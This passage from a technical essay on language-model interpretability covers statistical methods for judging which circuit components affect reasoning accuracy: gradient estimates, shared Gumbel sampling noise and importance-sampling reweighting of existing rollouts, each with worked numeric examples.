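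Whether one sampled answer is correct has no usable gradient, but the probability of a correct answer does. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the formula that developers use to train language models on such rewards. It extends directly to circuits. Multiply the output of component v by a factor α_v, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 after zero ablation. The effect of a small change in this factor is

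∂F / ∂α_v = E_{y ∼ P_M} [ (f(y) − b) × ∂ log P_M(y | x) / ∂α_v ]

Here b is a baseline that reduces noise, such as the average score of the other rollouts for the same prompt. The formula measures whether strengthening the component would make the successful texts more likely relative to the unsuccessful ones. One backward pass through a rollout gives this slope for every component, so the researcher needs only the full model's 1,600 rollouts, or 12.8 million tokens.

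The estimate is noisy for long texts because the log-probability is a sum over thousands of tokens. If the slope at each token varies by about 0.1, the total over 8,000 tokens varies by 0.1 × √8,000, or about 9. With accuracy near 50%, the average over 1,600 rollouts would then have a standard error of about 11 percentage points when extrapolated to full ablation, so only components with very large effects would stand out. A slope calculated from next-token predictions on fixed traces is less noisy, but it gives a shift in prediction from "so" to "thus" as much weight as an equally large shift in a decisive number.

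Gradients describe the effects of small changes, whereas ablation is a large change, and different gradient approximations can disagree. Li and Subramani compared two gradient-based methods and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores for the same components. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than a single method's circuits for two different tasks.

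Rollouts that test only the selected components can confirm that those components matter but can't show whether the screening missed others, so researchers should also test a random sample of the rejected components. If none of 60 sampled components has a detectable effect, then with 95% confidence no more than about 5% of the 480 rejected components, or 24, have one.

### Sharing the sampling noise

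Two rollouts often differ only because the program drew different random numbers. Researchers can reduce this variation by giving the model and the circuit the same random numbers, usually with the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each token in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. Each token still has exactly its normal probability of being picked, and all the randomness comes from the drawn numbers, which researchers can save and reuse.

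Suppose the logits of "so" and "thus" are 2.0 and 1.5, and the noise values are 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model outputs "thus". If ablation raises the logit of "so" to 2.1, the same noise still gives "thus", but if ablation raises it to 2.5, the output changes to "so". *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recorded noise in this way to generate alternative versions of student writing.

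Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show how much this can save when comparing two models. If their scores are R₁ and R₂,

variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × Cov(R₁, R₂)

where both variances are of the difference R₁ − R₂, and the covariance is between scores obtained with shared noise. If the same noise tends to make both models succeed or fail together, the difference is easier to measure. On computer science questions with one-letter answers, comparing Meta's 1B and 3B Llama models took 40% fewer samples for the same precision. For more similar models the saving reached 75%, and for very different ones it was practically zero.

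Sharing noise doesn't change either system's average score, but changes how often they disagree. If a question has two possible one-token answers, one model might get it right 50% of the time and another 60%. With separate noise, the second model alone is right in 30% of paired runs, and the first alone in 20%. With shared noise, the figures are 10% and 0%. Sharing noise would help with the flip counts discussed earlier, because two copies of the same model would produce no flips apart from those caused by numerical errors.

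The benefit depends on the two texts staying similar, which is a problem for traces. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, worked out which noise could have produced an existing text and replayed it in an altered model. They used continuations of up to 25 tokens. In one case, replaying the noise in an instruction-tuned version of Llama changed a man's birthday from 28 to 24 October, and then his profession from regulator to politician. Ravfogel and colleagues observe that small differences in token choice accumulate rapidly.

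After two texts diverge, the noise for token 500 applies to different sentences and no longer keeps the outcomes correlated. Even with Hu and colleagues' densest adapters, the most likely token differed from the original model's at about one in 11 positions, so shared noise would probably lose most of its value early in an 8,000-token trace. Ablating one head may leave the texts identical for longer. If so, the first difference is useful evidence because it identifies a word that the ablation changed. The researcher could then let the full model continue from both versions to see whether that word affected the answer.

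### Reweighting existing rollouts

The third approach avoids generating text with the circuit. The researcher takes the full model's rollouts and gives more weight to the texts that the circuit would have been more likely to write. This is *importance sampling*, and the weight of a text is

w(y) = P_C(y | x) / P_M(y | x)

The circuit's expected score is then the average of w(y) f(y) over the full model's rollouts. Scoring an existing text takes only one forward pass, so the same 1,600 rollouts could in principle be reused for all 500 components.

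But the weight is a product of one ratio for every token, so small differences multiply. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with length. A few texts then dominate the average, which reduces the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one of 16 rollouts has a weight of 12 and the other fifteen have 0.2 each, the effective sample size is about 1.6.

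The KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts indicates how bad this will be. If the logarithm of the weight roughly follows a normal curve and the divergence is D nats, the effective share of the sample is e^(−2D). That share is about half at 0.35 nats and about 14% at 1 nat. In the earlier example, 0.01 nats per token added up to 80 nats over the trace, which leaves an effective share of about 3 in 10⁷⁰. Keeping half the sample over 8,000 tokens would require a divergence of about 0.00004 nats per token.

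The sample may also show no sign of this failure. For instance, if the circuit tends to get stuck in loops, the estimate will miss them, just as fixed-trace scoring does. Some common sampling settings worsen the problem by giving unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero, so no number of rollouts would include them.

Developers who train models on slightly outdated samples face the same problem and often weight each token by its own ratio. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this reduces the variance but ignores differences in the preceding text. Using per-token ratios to evaluate a circuit would amount to fixed-trace scoring again.

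Reweighting can still work for the experiment suggested earlier, in which a researcher ablates some heads only while the model writes one important sentence. The full model writes everything after that sentence in both conditions, so the later ratios all equal 1. If the sentence has 30 tokens, the weight is a product of only 30 ratios. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 0.3 nats, and 100 existing rollouts have an effective sample size of about 55. The researcher could test many sets of heads this way without generating new text. The method is least precise when an ablation changes the sentence a lot, and those cases would need new rollouts.
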